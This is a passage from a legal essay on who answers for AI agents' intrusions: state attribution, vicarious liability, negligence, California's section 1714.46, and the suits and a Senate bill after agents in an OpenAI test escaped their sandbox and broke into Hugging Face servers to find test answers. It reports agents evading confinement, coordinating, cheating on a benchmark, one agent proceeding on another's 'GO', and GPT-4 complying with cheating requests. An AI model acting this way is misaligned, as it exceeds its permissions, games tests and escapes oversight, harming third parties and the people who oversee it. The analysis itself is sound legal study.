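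Article 16 does not cover help to a private group, so the ministry's payments to the contractor fall outside it. It might apply to an allied government that lent the ministry computing power or a hacking agent. But if the control tests are not met and the theft remains the contractor's act, the ally has not helped a state to commit it. The ally could then be responsible only for assisting another wrong by the ministry's state, such as paying for the theft, if that was itself unlawful. Article 16 is therefore more useful in Version A, where the ministry ordered the copying.

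Even there, the ally is responsible only if it knew what it was helping with. The Commission does not expect a state that gives aid to bear the risk that the recipient will divert it to unlawful purposes. An ally that supplied a general-purpose model for office work would not be responsible if the ministry used it to attack the port. It would find it much harder to avoid responsibility if its engineers had adapted the agent to the port's network.

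The Bosnian case shows how hard this standard is to meet. The International Court of Justice applied a similar idea of assistance in deciding whether Serbia was complicit in the genocide. It cleared Serbia of complicity because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia was supplying the Bosnian Serb army's leaders while clearly aware that genocide was about to happen or under way. Awareness of a serious risk was enough to trigger the duty to prevent genocide, but not to establish complicity.

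The Nuhanovic Foundation explains that an assisting state must compensate victims only for the consequences that result from its help, not for all the consequences of the wrong. If the ministry already had plenty of computing power, the ally's share of the compensation might be small.

### Claiming the act afterwards

The International Court of Justice's 1980 judgment on the Tehran hostages treated Iran's responsibility as changing over time. At first, Iran was responsible only for a failure of due diligence, because it did not protect the American embassy or promptly end the students' seizure of it. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to keep the hostages to put pressure on Washington, Iran was responsible for holding the hostages as well as for failing to free them.

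The Commission says that a state must adopt private conduct clearly and unequivocally under Article 11, although a court can infer adoption from what the state does. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said it was theoretically possible that "patriotic hackers" had interfered in American elections, and Chatham House doubts that such remarks alone would make Russia responsible.

Adoption can also resolve doubts about who was behind an act. In 1960 a group of Israelis seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina and took him to Israel, which put him on trial. Israel's foreign minister called the captors volunteers and neither admitted nor denied Argentina's charge that the government was involved. The Commission suggests this may be an example of a state adopting private conduct. If so, it would not matter whether Israel had sent the group.

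A ministry that wants to preserve its deniability will normally avoid adopting an agent's conduct as its own. But the contractor's agent may still have access to the port's network after the first theft. If the ministry finds out and tells the contractor to keep that access open, its decision resembles Iran's decision to keep the hostages. A court could treat the message as an instruction under Article 8, which would make the ministry's state responsible for whatever the agent copied from then on. Holding the state responsible for the first theft would be harder. The Commission favours applying Article 11 retroactively when a state's adoption is unequivocal, but a private message to a contractor may not be clear enough.

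## When a firm answers for its agent

The tests of instruction, control and adoption determine when a state is responsible. In Version D of the port case, where a competing firm's agent left a permitted test and copied the files, the port operator would sue the firm in a domestic court under different rules. A firm can be liable for someone else's wrong because of its relationship with the wrongdoer, or for its own carelessness. Judges developed the first kind of liability for clerks, drivers and sales agents, and it is uncertain how much of it applies to software.

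In July 2026 something very like Version D happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken into some of its servers and reached internal datasets and credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events but did not know which model was behind it. At that point it had good records of the attack but nobody to accuse, like the port operator in Version E.

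Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models, including one it never meant to release, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had left off the filters that normally keep its models from dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do. The agents were supposed to have no open internet access. Some of them got around this restriction, shared what they learned with one another, and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's solutions.

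OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a security alert on July 19 led the company's staff to the agents, and that they made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in a later lawsuit, alleges instead that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, Hugging Face learned who the intruder was because OpenAI came forward.

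OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as dangerous actions "that no human directed", and no evidence of an order has emerged. The company had little to gain from the break-in, which did not improve the agents' test scores. The incident therefore tests the denial "it acted on its own" in a case where the denial appears sincere.

But much of OpenAI's account could also help a claimant. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from that group. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp the significance of this, and the tests resumed. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring the models' reasoning on these tests. It believes that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more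 than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure about its Mythos 5 model's conduct in the UK AI Security Institute's test that month.

### Employees

An employer has to pay for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer took every reasonable precaution. An act normally stays within that scope even if it breaks the employer's rules. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. The company had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because the driver was doing the company's work, even though he did it in a way the company had forbidden.

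Employers usually escape liability when the employee was acting for private reasons. In 2014 an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, who resented being disciplined, published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the auditor had been pursuing a personal vendetta. Some American courts hold employers liable even when the employee was not trying to serve them. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a sailor returning drunk to a Coast Guard ship turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock and flooded it. A federal appeals court held the government liable because such damage was a characteristic risk of running ships.

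If a human tester at the competing firm had left the test and copied the port's files, the firm's liability would depend on the tester's reasons. An AI agent has no grudges or time off, so it is hard to imagine it acting for private reasons. The agents at Hugging Face were still trying to pass the test they had been set, much as the bus driver was still trying to win passengers. The firm in Version D would probably have to pay under the reasoning in either *Limpus* or *Bushey*.

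Vicarious liability requires an employee who has done wrong. An AI agent is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty, so on a strict view it has committed no wrong for the firm to answer for. Calling the agent a tool helps the firm, because the owner of a tool is generally liable only for harm that the owner intended or carelessly allowed. The same label does not help a ministry, since it makes the agent's acts the ministry's own.

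If a bank clerk carelessly sends a customer's file to a stranger, the bank is vicariously liable, however well it trained the clerk. If a program makes the same mistake, the bank can argue that it chose and tested the program carefully, and the customer then has to show what the bank did wrong. The customer could also have sued the clerk, but can't sue the program. This gives firms a legal reason to replace people with software, in addition to saving on wages.

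### Contractors, authority and ratification

A firm is not normally liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, someone who runs a separate business and decides how to do the work. Barclays Bank sent job applicants to a doctor for medical examinations, and 126 of them later alleged that the doctor had sexually assaulted them. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that the bank was not vicariously liable. The doctor had other clients, could refuse the bank's work and probably carried separate insurance.

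An AI agent does not meet this description. It has no business or money of its own, and it cannot turn work down. If a court compares the agent in Version D to a human worker, an employee is a much closer match than a contractor. However, the company that supplies or operates an agent can be a contractor, and a firm that buys its agents as a service will want to argue that the supplier was doing the work.

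Liability can also depend on authority. A human agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. Since software has no beliefs in the sense this rule requires, a court would have to look at the goal and permissions that people gave it. The firm in Version D authorised its agent to attack only the machines inside the test. The firm failed to block the agent from reaching the port's server, but that is different from allowing it to do so.

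Apparent authority is easier to apply to software, because it depends on what an outsider reasonably believes. If a firm's conduct leads a customer to think that someone may speak for it, that person's statements bind the firm. A chatbot on an airline's website creates the same impression as a clerk at its desk. This rule does little to help the port operator in Version D, which never dealt with the agent or relied on anything it said. It would help more if the agent had obtained a password by writing to the port's help desk from the firm's official email address and claiming to be arranging a joint security check.

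A firm can also ratify an act after the fact, by approving it or keeping its benefits while knowing what happened. Traditionally, the person must have acted, or claimed to act, on the firm's behalf, and it is not obvious that a program can do either. The port operator may not need to prove ratification. If the firm's bid team opens the stolen files and adjusts its price, the firm is misusing confidential information through its own employees, whatever the agent's legal status. If the firm reports the theft and deletes the files, it has not ratified the theft.

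### The firm's own carelessness

A negligence claim avoids most of these problems because it is about what people at the firm did. The port operator would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that omitting a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that properly isolating the test would cost the competing firm $40,000 and cut the chance of the agent breaking into somebody's network from 5% to 1%, and that a break-in would do $3 million of damage. Isolation would prevent an expected loss of 0.04 × $3 million = $120,000, so omitting it would be careless. If the chance had been only 0.1% to begin with, even perfect isolation would have prevented an expected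 loss of just $3,000, and the firm could reasonably have gone without it.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on what a reasonable tester would have expected. In 2024, a firm that ran the same kind of test could have said with some justification that nobody expected an agent to break out. That is much harder to say now that OpenAI's agents have escaped an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

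The port operator has another problem, unrelated to AI, because courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, local businesses sued the gas company for the customers they had lost while residents were away. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because they had suffered no injury to people or property. A lost port contract looks like the same kind of loss. The operator also has to show that the theft caused that loss. If nobody at the competing firm looked at the files, the operator's only loss may be the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing its network.

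Statutes on hacking and trade secrets can fill this gap, but they usually require the defendant to have known something, and in Version D nobody at the firm knew.

### The dispute over agency law

Legal scholars disagree about how much the law of human agents can help here. Kolt uses it mainly to diagnose the difficulty, which is the familiar principal-agent problem with software as the agent. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work, because bonuses and the threat of dismissal do not motivate software, and it may act too fast and for reasons too obscure for ordinary supervision. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal arrangements that make agents' activities visible and hold someone liable for them.

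Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more optimistic in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They argue that programs must interact through defined channels, and that these channels can constrain an AI agent, perhaps more reliably than legal rules constrain people. They reject legal personhood for AI agents and hold humans responsible for what the agents do.

The Hugging Face incident is a problem for the first part of that argument, because the agents were confined to a defined channel, a service for installing software packages, and used it to get out. However, OpenAI later found that the software and standing instructions it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers could make the models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. Desai and Riedl seem to be right that such discipline is possible, but OpenAI had not applied it at the time of the incident, so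 it did not help Hugging Face.

Much of the law makes liability depend on what the wrongdoer intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin warn that if AI programs have no intentions, their owners might escape liability whenever a program does the work. They propose judging AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and holding the people and organisations that use it to those standards. They argue that replacing a person with a program should not reduce a firm's duty.

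That principle would deal with the bank and its clerk, but it doesn't specify whose conduct has to be reasonable. A court could ask whether the bank took reasonable care over the program, which is ordinary negligence. Or it could ask whether a careful human in the program's place would have sent the file, and make the bank pay if not. The second test is much closer to vicarious liability, and it suits Version D, since no careful human tester would have wandered into the port's network. It is also the only test under which a firm can't reduce its liability by replacing its clerks with programs. Its drawback is that a firm with excellent precautions would still pay for some accidents, but employers have long had to do the same for accidents caused by their employees.

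All three accounts treat the user or deployer as the main principal. Christina Lee, another legal scholar, points to "shadow principals", the parties other than the user who steer an agent. A human agent owes loyalty to the principal and must not secretly serve anyone else, but an AI agent has tendencies its developer trained into it and may also be following standing instructions from its provider that the user never sees. A travel agent program might favour a hotel chain that pays the provider. Outsiders then see the user as the principal, although the agent made some of its choices to suit another company.

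In Version D, the competing firm may say that the developer trained the model to keep trying when it should have given up. OpenAI has acknowledged something similar, reporting that training had reinforced its models' habit of probing their surroundings for ways to cheat. The argument is fair if the firm bought the model and could not have known about this tendency. It justifies dividing the damages between the firm and the developer, and might support a separate claim against the developer for a defective product (the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software). But the firm still chose to run the test, so the argument does not justify denying the port operator compensation.

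An agent can also take orders from other agents. One agent in the Hugging Face incident hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO". Agency law would not treat that message as authorisation, because authorisation has to come from the principal and the other agent was not a person who could give it. This is another foreseeable failure for a company that runs hundreds of agents at once.

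### The defence California removed

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316 added this rule as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Defendants may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may show that somebody else was partly at fault.

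The bill was a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) identified no defendant who had won with this argument, and cited Air Canada as its example of one that had tried. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, said they understood the bill's aim but feared courts might exclude any evidence about how the AI had behaved. In September 2025 the California Legislature amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

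The surviving defences matter because the same facts can support both a forbidden argument and a permitted one. The firm in Version D could not argue in a Californian court that the agent, not the firm, took the port's files. But it could call the same engineers to testify that nobody in the industry expected an agent to leave a sealed test, and argue that the harm was therefore unforeseeable. If the court believed them, a negligence claim might fail as it would have before 2026. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

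Section 1714.46 also does not make anyone liable. The Senate committee noted that plaintiffs still have to establish every element of their claims, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, wrote that it would not make a case any easier to prove. The section therefore stops a firm from treating its agent as a separate wrongdoer, but it does not treat the agent as the firm's employee.

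### The suits against OpenAI

On September 29, 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident. The complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing others to access them. LASST relies on section 1714.46 to block the defense that the agents acted alone. It argues that OpenAI was both developer and deployer and "is thus responsible".

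That last step probably overstates what the section does, given how the Senate committee understood it. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness, meaning that they deliberately avoided confirming what they suspected. The warning signs in May help with this, but knowing that agents have been reaching the internet falls short of knowing that they will attack another company. The words "causes to be accessed" let LASST avoid most of the argument in *Amazon v. Perplexity* about whether software can "access" anything.

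LASST was not the victim, which complicates its case. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. Bot Mutiny reports LASST's claim that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. In a 2023 case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court accepted that staff time can count as such a loss if an organisation spends it responding to a threat to its existing mission, and not on preparing the lawsuit. Section 1714.46 raises a similar question, because it refers to AI that has harmed "the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that its agents had no contact with LASST.

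LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI to access other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It is not asking for damages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the break-in a serious incident but the suit "completely without merit". No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

Hugging Face would be a more natural claimant, but it has chosen to bargain. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI had agreed to neither when the article appeared. A victim in the same small industry as the firm that harmed it may have good reasons not to sue, and if it settles, no court will decide whether that firm was liable.

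California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a second suit on November 16, 2026, which avoids several of LASST's problems. The state does not have to show that it lost money. It accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, so much of the case concerns how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations address what section 1714.46 leaves open. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

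Pusateri replied that the state was singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a reasonable complaint about fairness, but if every lab knew that agents misbehave in this way, OpenAI can hardly claim that the misbehavior was unforeseeable. It could argue instead that its precautions were normal for the industry, which courts treat as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. Learned Hand made this point in a 1932 case about tugboats that had no radios to receive storm warnings, at a time when few tugs carried them.

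### An empty subsidiary

Suppose the agent in Version D belongs to a subsidiary that the competing firm set up to run risky tests. The subsidiary rents its servers, has two employees and owns $100,000. The port operator proves $3 million of damage and wins its case, but it collects at most $100,000. This is because a company's shareholders are not normally liable for its debts, even when the only shareholder is another company.

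The arrangement also weakens the incentive to take care. Isolating the test would cost $40,000 and prevent an expected loss of $120,000, so a firm that had to pay in full would do it. The subsidiary can lose no more than $100,000, so cutting the risk by four percentage points reduces its expected loss by only $4,000, and it will skip the precaution. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It requires no bad faith, although a parent company that understood the sums could set things up this way on purpose.

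Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owner pay, but not merely because a company is poor. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs sued the owner personally. The state's highest court held that thin insurance was not enough and that the pedestrian would have to show the owner had run the business as a personal one. The port operator would look for similar signs, such as a shared bank account or a parent that took out the subsidiary's money whenever it pleased.

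The port operator would usually do better to look for something the parent did itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant, the US Supreme Court held that a parent was not liable for the pollution merely because it owned and controlled the subsidiary, but would be liable if it had run the plant's operations directly. If the competing firm's own engineers wrote the agent's instructions and decided to leave the internet connection open, the port operator can sue the firm for their carelessness without challenging the subsidiary's separate status. Both suits against OpenAI name the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, as well as OpenAI Group PBC, but the plaintiffs will presumably have to show what the foundation itself did.

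Section 1714.46 helps a little here because a parent that "developed" or "modified" the agent cannot blame the agent's autonomy, even if the subsidiary ran it. But the section does not change the rules for piercing the corporate veil.

### An outside contractor

If the firm hires a security company to run the test and that company's agent copies the files, the firm is usually not liable, and the port operator has to sue the contractor. But the firm is liable for its own carelessness if it hired the cheapest bidder without asking how it would contain its agents. The firm is also liable if it told the contractor to do what caused the harm, or if it kept control of part of the work and handled that part badly, for example by insisting on an internet connection.

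In many American states, a firm that hires someone to do inherently dangerous work, such as blasting, also remains liable for some of the harm. Testing an agent's hacking ability with its safety filters off might now qualify, because it is especially dangerous even when the contractor is competent. OpenAI itself calls the July incident a "warning shot" for the world. No court seems to have extended the rule this far, and judges may prefer to limit it to physical dangers. A firm that asked only for a routine check of its own website would also have a good argument that it had not ordered anything dangerous.

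The contract will probably require the contractor to cover any losses. That clause settles who pays between the two companies, but it does not bind the port operator, and the contractor can pay only as much as its assets and insurance allow.

Section 1714.46 constrains a firm less if it hires a contractor than if it runs its own agents. It is unclear whether a firm has "used" AI when someone else ran the agent for it. If it has, it cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can say that someone else was in charge, since the section expressly allows evidence of another party's fault. California has therefore given firms that want to be able to deny responsibility a reason to let contractors run their agents.

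## Vague goals, knowledge and intent

A firm can admit that it ran an agent and still argue that it gave the agent a lawful goal. Suppose the principal in Version B of the port case is a competing firm instead of a ministry. A manager tells the firm's agent to find out what the port operator will bid, and the agent breaks into the operator's server and copies the files. The manager never mentioned the server. Whether anyone at the firm committed an offence depends largely on what the manager wanted, knew or suspected.

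### Cheating by delegation

Experiments suggest that people cheat more when they can get a dishonest result without having to ask for one. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and were paid more for reporting a higher number, so they could earn more by lying.

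Some participants reported the numbers themselves. Others instructed a program to do it for them, in one of three ways:

- **Rules:** the participant wrote down what the program should report for each number.
- **Examples:** the participant chose whether the program would learn from honest, partly dishonest or wholly dishonest reports.
- **A goal:** the participant set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

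About 95% of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. The share fell to about 75% with rules, roughly half with examples and between 12% and 16% with the dial. Participants who cheated by rule had to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the program to report a 6 whenever the die showed a 2, while those using the dial only had to ask for profit. The pattern was similar whether participants had to delegate or chose to.

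In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model to carry out. Participants did not consistently ask models to cheat more than they asked people to, but the models complied much more often. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time. In a similar task about reporting income for tax, the rates were about a quarter for humans and 60% for GPT-4. Telling a model not to misreport made it less likely to comply with requests to cheat, but usually did not stop it completely. The models were a generation or two behind those of 2026, so the exact rates are out of date, but a firm that replaces staff with software still loses people who might have refused to cheat.

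Delegation also made people more selfish in experiments that involved no machines. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had some participants repeatedly decide how much money to share with a stranger, while others hired an agent to decide for them. Strangers received much less when an agent decided, and often almost nothing. Participants who hired agents never had to ask them to share less, because they could replace a generous agent with another.

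In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied who gets blamed when an unfair decision is delegated. One player could divide money fairly, divide it unfairly at the expense of two others, or leave the choice to a fellow player who would also gain from the unfair division. One of those two could then pay to reduce other players' earnings. When the fellow player chose the unfair division, the losers mostly punished that player and largely spared the one who had delegated. The chance to avoid punishment was a strong motive for delegating.

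These games were played for small sums between anonymous players, and in the die-roll task only the experimenter lost money. A firm has lawyers, auditors and more money at stake, which could make cheating more or less likely. Vagueness may also matter less to an intelligence service, whose officers can order break-ins under their own country's law and may feel no need to avoid explicit orders. Even if most people given the dial ask for some dishonesty, that doesn't prove that a particular manager intended it.

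Some people who give agents vague goals are themselves the victims. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman could not pay, and spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. His instruction was about as vague as the manager's in Version B, but he plainly did not want the result.

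### Five instructions and five degrees of fault

Criminal law grades blame by a person's state of mind. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), which many American states have drawn on, sets out four levels. People act with **purpose** if they aim at the act or result, and with **knowledge** if they are practically certain of it, whether or not they want it. **Recklessness** means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and **negligence** means failing to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have. Courts often treat **wilful blindness**, or deliberately not confirming what one suspects, as equivalent to knowledge.

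The manager might have given any of these five instructions:

| Instruction to the agent | What the manager has in mind | Degree of fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Copy the bid files from the port operator's server" | Wants the files copied | Purpose |
| "Get me the exact figure in their sealed bid tonight" | Is practically certain that only a break-in can produce it | Knowledge |
| "Find out what they will bid, and leave out how you did it" | Thinks a break-in is likely and arranges not to hear of one | Wilful blindness |
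| "Find out what they will bid" | Knows this agent sometimes breaks into systems, and takes the chance | Recklessness |
| "Win the tender" | Has not thought about break-ins at all | Negligence, or no fault |

The middle column of the table matters more than the first. "Win the tender" would belong near the top if the agent had won the previous tender by stealing files and the manager hoped it would do so again. "Find out what they will bid" might involve no fault if the agent could read only newspapers. The wording of an instruction is evidence of the manager's state of mind, and vaguer wording is weaker evidence.

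Firms that frequently use agents will also have some idea of how likely a break-in is. Suppose an agent breaks into somebody's system in 3% of research tasks and the firm sets it 200 such tasks a year. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. The manager is then practically certain that the agent will break in somewhere this year, but the risk is only 3% for the task involving the port operator.

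Courts don't usually treat that kind of statistical certainty as knowledge of a particular crime. A construction company may be nearly certain that someone will die over twenty years of building bridges, but it does not commit murder when someone does. Recklessness fits the manager better, and it depends on whether the risk was justified. The bridge builder can point to the value of bridges and to its safety measures. A 3% chance of burglary to learn a competitor's price would be much harder to justify, especially if an approval step would have removed most of the risk.

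Employees of a large firm may also each know only part of what its agent has done. An engineer may have seen the agent break into a server, while the manager who writes its next instruction has heard nothing about it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what a bank's employees knew about its duty to report large cash withdrawals. That approach would help a prosecutor here, but other courts have been reluctant to find intent by combining what several innocent employees knew.

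### Arranging not to know

The US Supreme Court set out the modern American test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company had bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without mentioning that the product was a copy, and the lawyer found no problem. The court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. This was a civil patent case, but the court took the idea from criminal law.

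The company had given its lawyer a lawful task and withheld the one fact that mattered. A manager who suspects a break-in and tells the agent to report only the final number does something similar, as does one who switches off the logs after an odd result. Failing to read a long log is different, because the test requires both suspicion and a deliberate step. A firm that never kept logs because they cost money to store may have been careless, but it was not wilfully blind.

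In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent for "a comprehensive report on market trends", and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. They argue that such a general prompt is no evidence of specific knowledge or wilful blindness. They would have courts examine how the system worked, treating its pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a measure of care.

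Safety features are the most useful of these for judging the manager, because people chose them. The agent's pursuit of goals is less useful, because an agent can single-mindedly go after a set of files when its owner didn't want it to. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed this behaviour with a different target.

The manager's denial that the goal was unlawful also covers only the original instruction, not the later use of the stolen price. The American civil statute on trade secrets applies to anyone who uses a secret they know, or have "reason to know", was improperly obtained. An unpublished price that is correct to the cent would probably give the manager reason to know.

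### Hacking law and the missing human intruder

America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. When a human breaks in, one person chooses the target, sees the password prompt and decides to go on. In Version B, the manager chose the goal but never saw the prompt, while the agent encountered the prompt but has no intentions that the law recognises. A prosecutor cannot establish one person's guilt by combining the manager's goal with the agent's conduct.

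Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not be looking at charges under the present statute for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would produce something like a signed confession.

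The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees with Bailey. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim ignorance, and that after three or four incidents, the next is at least "knowing". This is a good argument for finding recklessness. But the statute requires intentional access, and a company can know that agents sometimes break into systems without intending this one to enter the port's server.

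One part of the statute covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then "recklessly causes damage". The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that prosecutors could use it against a company that sets a powerful model to exploit software flaws with its safeguards switched off. Recklessness is enough only for the damage, though, and the entry must still be intentional. Copying files without altering them may not count as damage.

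The statute handles cases like the Morris worm well. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the early internet. It affected about a tenth of the computers then connected, according to Harvard Law School. Morris said the purpose was to probe for security weaknesses. He had meant the worm to spread quietly, but he misjudged how often it would copy itself onto machines that already had it, and many of them crashed.

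Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended to cause damage. In 1991 the appeals court disagreed, reading "intentionally" as applying to the access and not to the harm that followed. Morris received probation, community service and a fine.

That precedent counts against a principal whose agent does more damage than expected after a planned break-in, but it doesn't cover the manager in Version B. Morris wrote code to get into other people's computers, by guessing passwords among other methods, and only the scale of the result was accidental. The manager asked for a number and didn't intend a break-in at all. *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), which Ballard Spahr cites, has the same limit, because the carmaker meant to reach its customers' cars with a software update and only the harm was unintended.

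A warning can change what a firm knows. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the trial judge found that Perplexity had carried on after Amazon sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. The appeals court stayed the judge's injunction, then lifted it in August 2026 for a different reason. If the port operator had written to the competing firm after an earlier intrusion, the manager's next vague instruction would look much worse.

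### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the hacking statute to make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley announced the plan the day before the September hearing at which Ohm spoke, and the two senators presented their AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

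Two accounts of the bill differ on what prosecutors would have to prove about operators. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes liability for "reckless deployment". The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes liability for operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss. In Version B, the first standard could let prosecutors charge the manager who knew the agent sometimes broke in and accepted the risk. The second would require them to prove knowledge, which covers only the top three rows of the table, and would require a court to decide what it means for software to be reckless.

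The threshold is lower for developers. In 葉's account, a developer is liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard. Every leading developer should know by now that its agents can hack, so liability would depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, which is a severe penalty for an offence that might require only carelessness.

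The bill would still not change the result in the last row of the table. A manager who said "win the tender" and never considered the risk would be negligent at worst, and as an operator would commit no crime under either account. Ohm favours holding developers strictly liable, so that nobody has to prove fault. Bailey doubts that amending the statute would help much, because the statute is supposed to be neutral between technologies.

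Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Hawley and Murphy have introduced the bill. No committee vote had been reported by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the senators will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Hiring people who do not know

Criminals used other people to carry out crimes long before they had software. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it personally. In the English case of *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't think the child needed it and left it on a shelf, where her own small son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's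 conviction for murder, even though the poison had reached the baby in a way she hadn't planned.

A principal who tells an AI agent to steal files is guilty without this doctrine, because the agent is a tool. The doctrine becomes useful when an agent hires people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a site where agents advertise small jobs for humans. One advertisement asked for somebody to hand a cold Pepsi to a man named David outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. An agent trying to get the port's bid could use the same kind of site to have one person photograph the staff entrance, another phone the help desk to ask who runs the network, and a third deliver a parcel. Each errand is legal, and none of the three people needs to know about the others.

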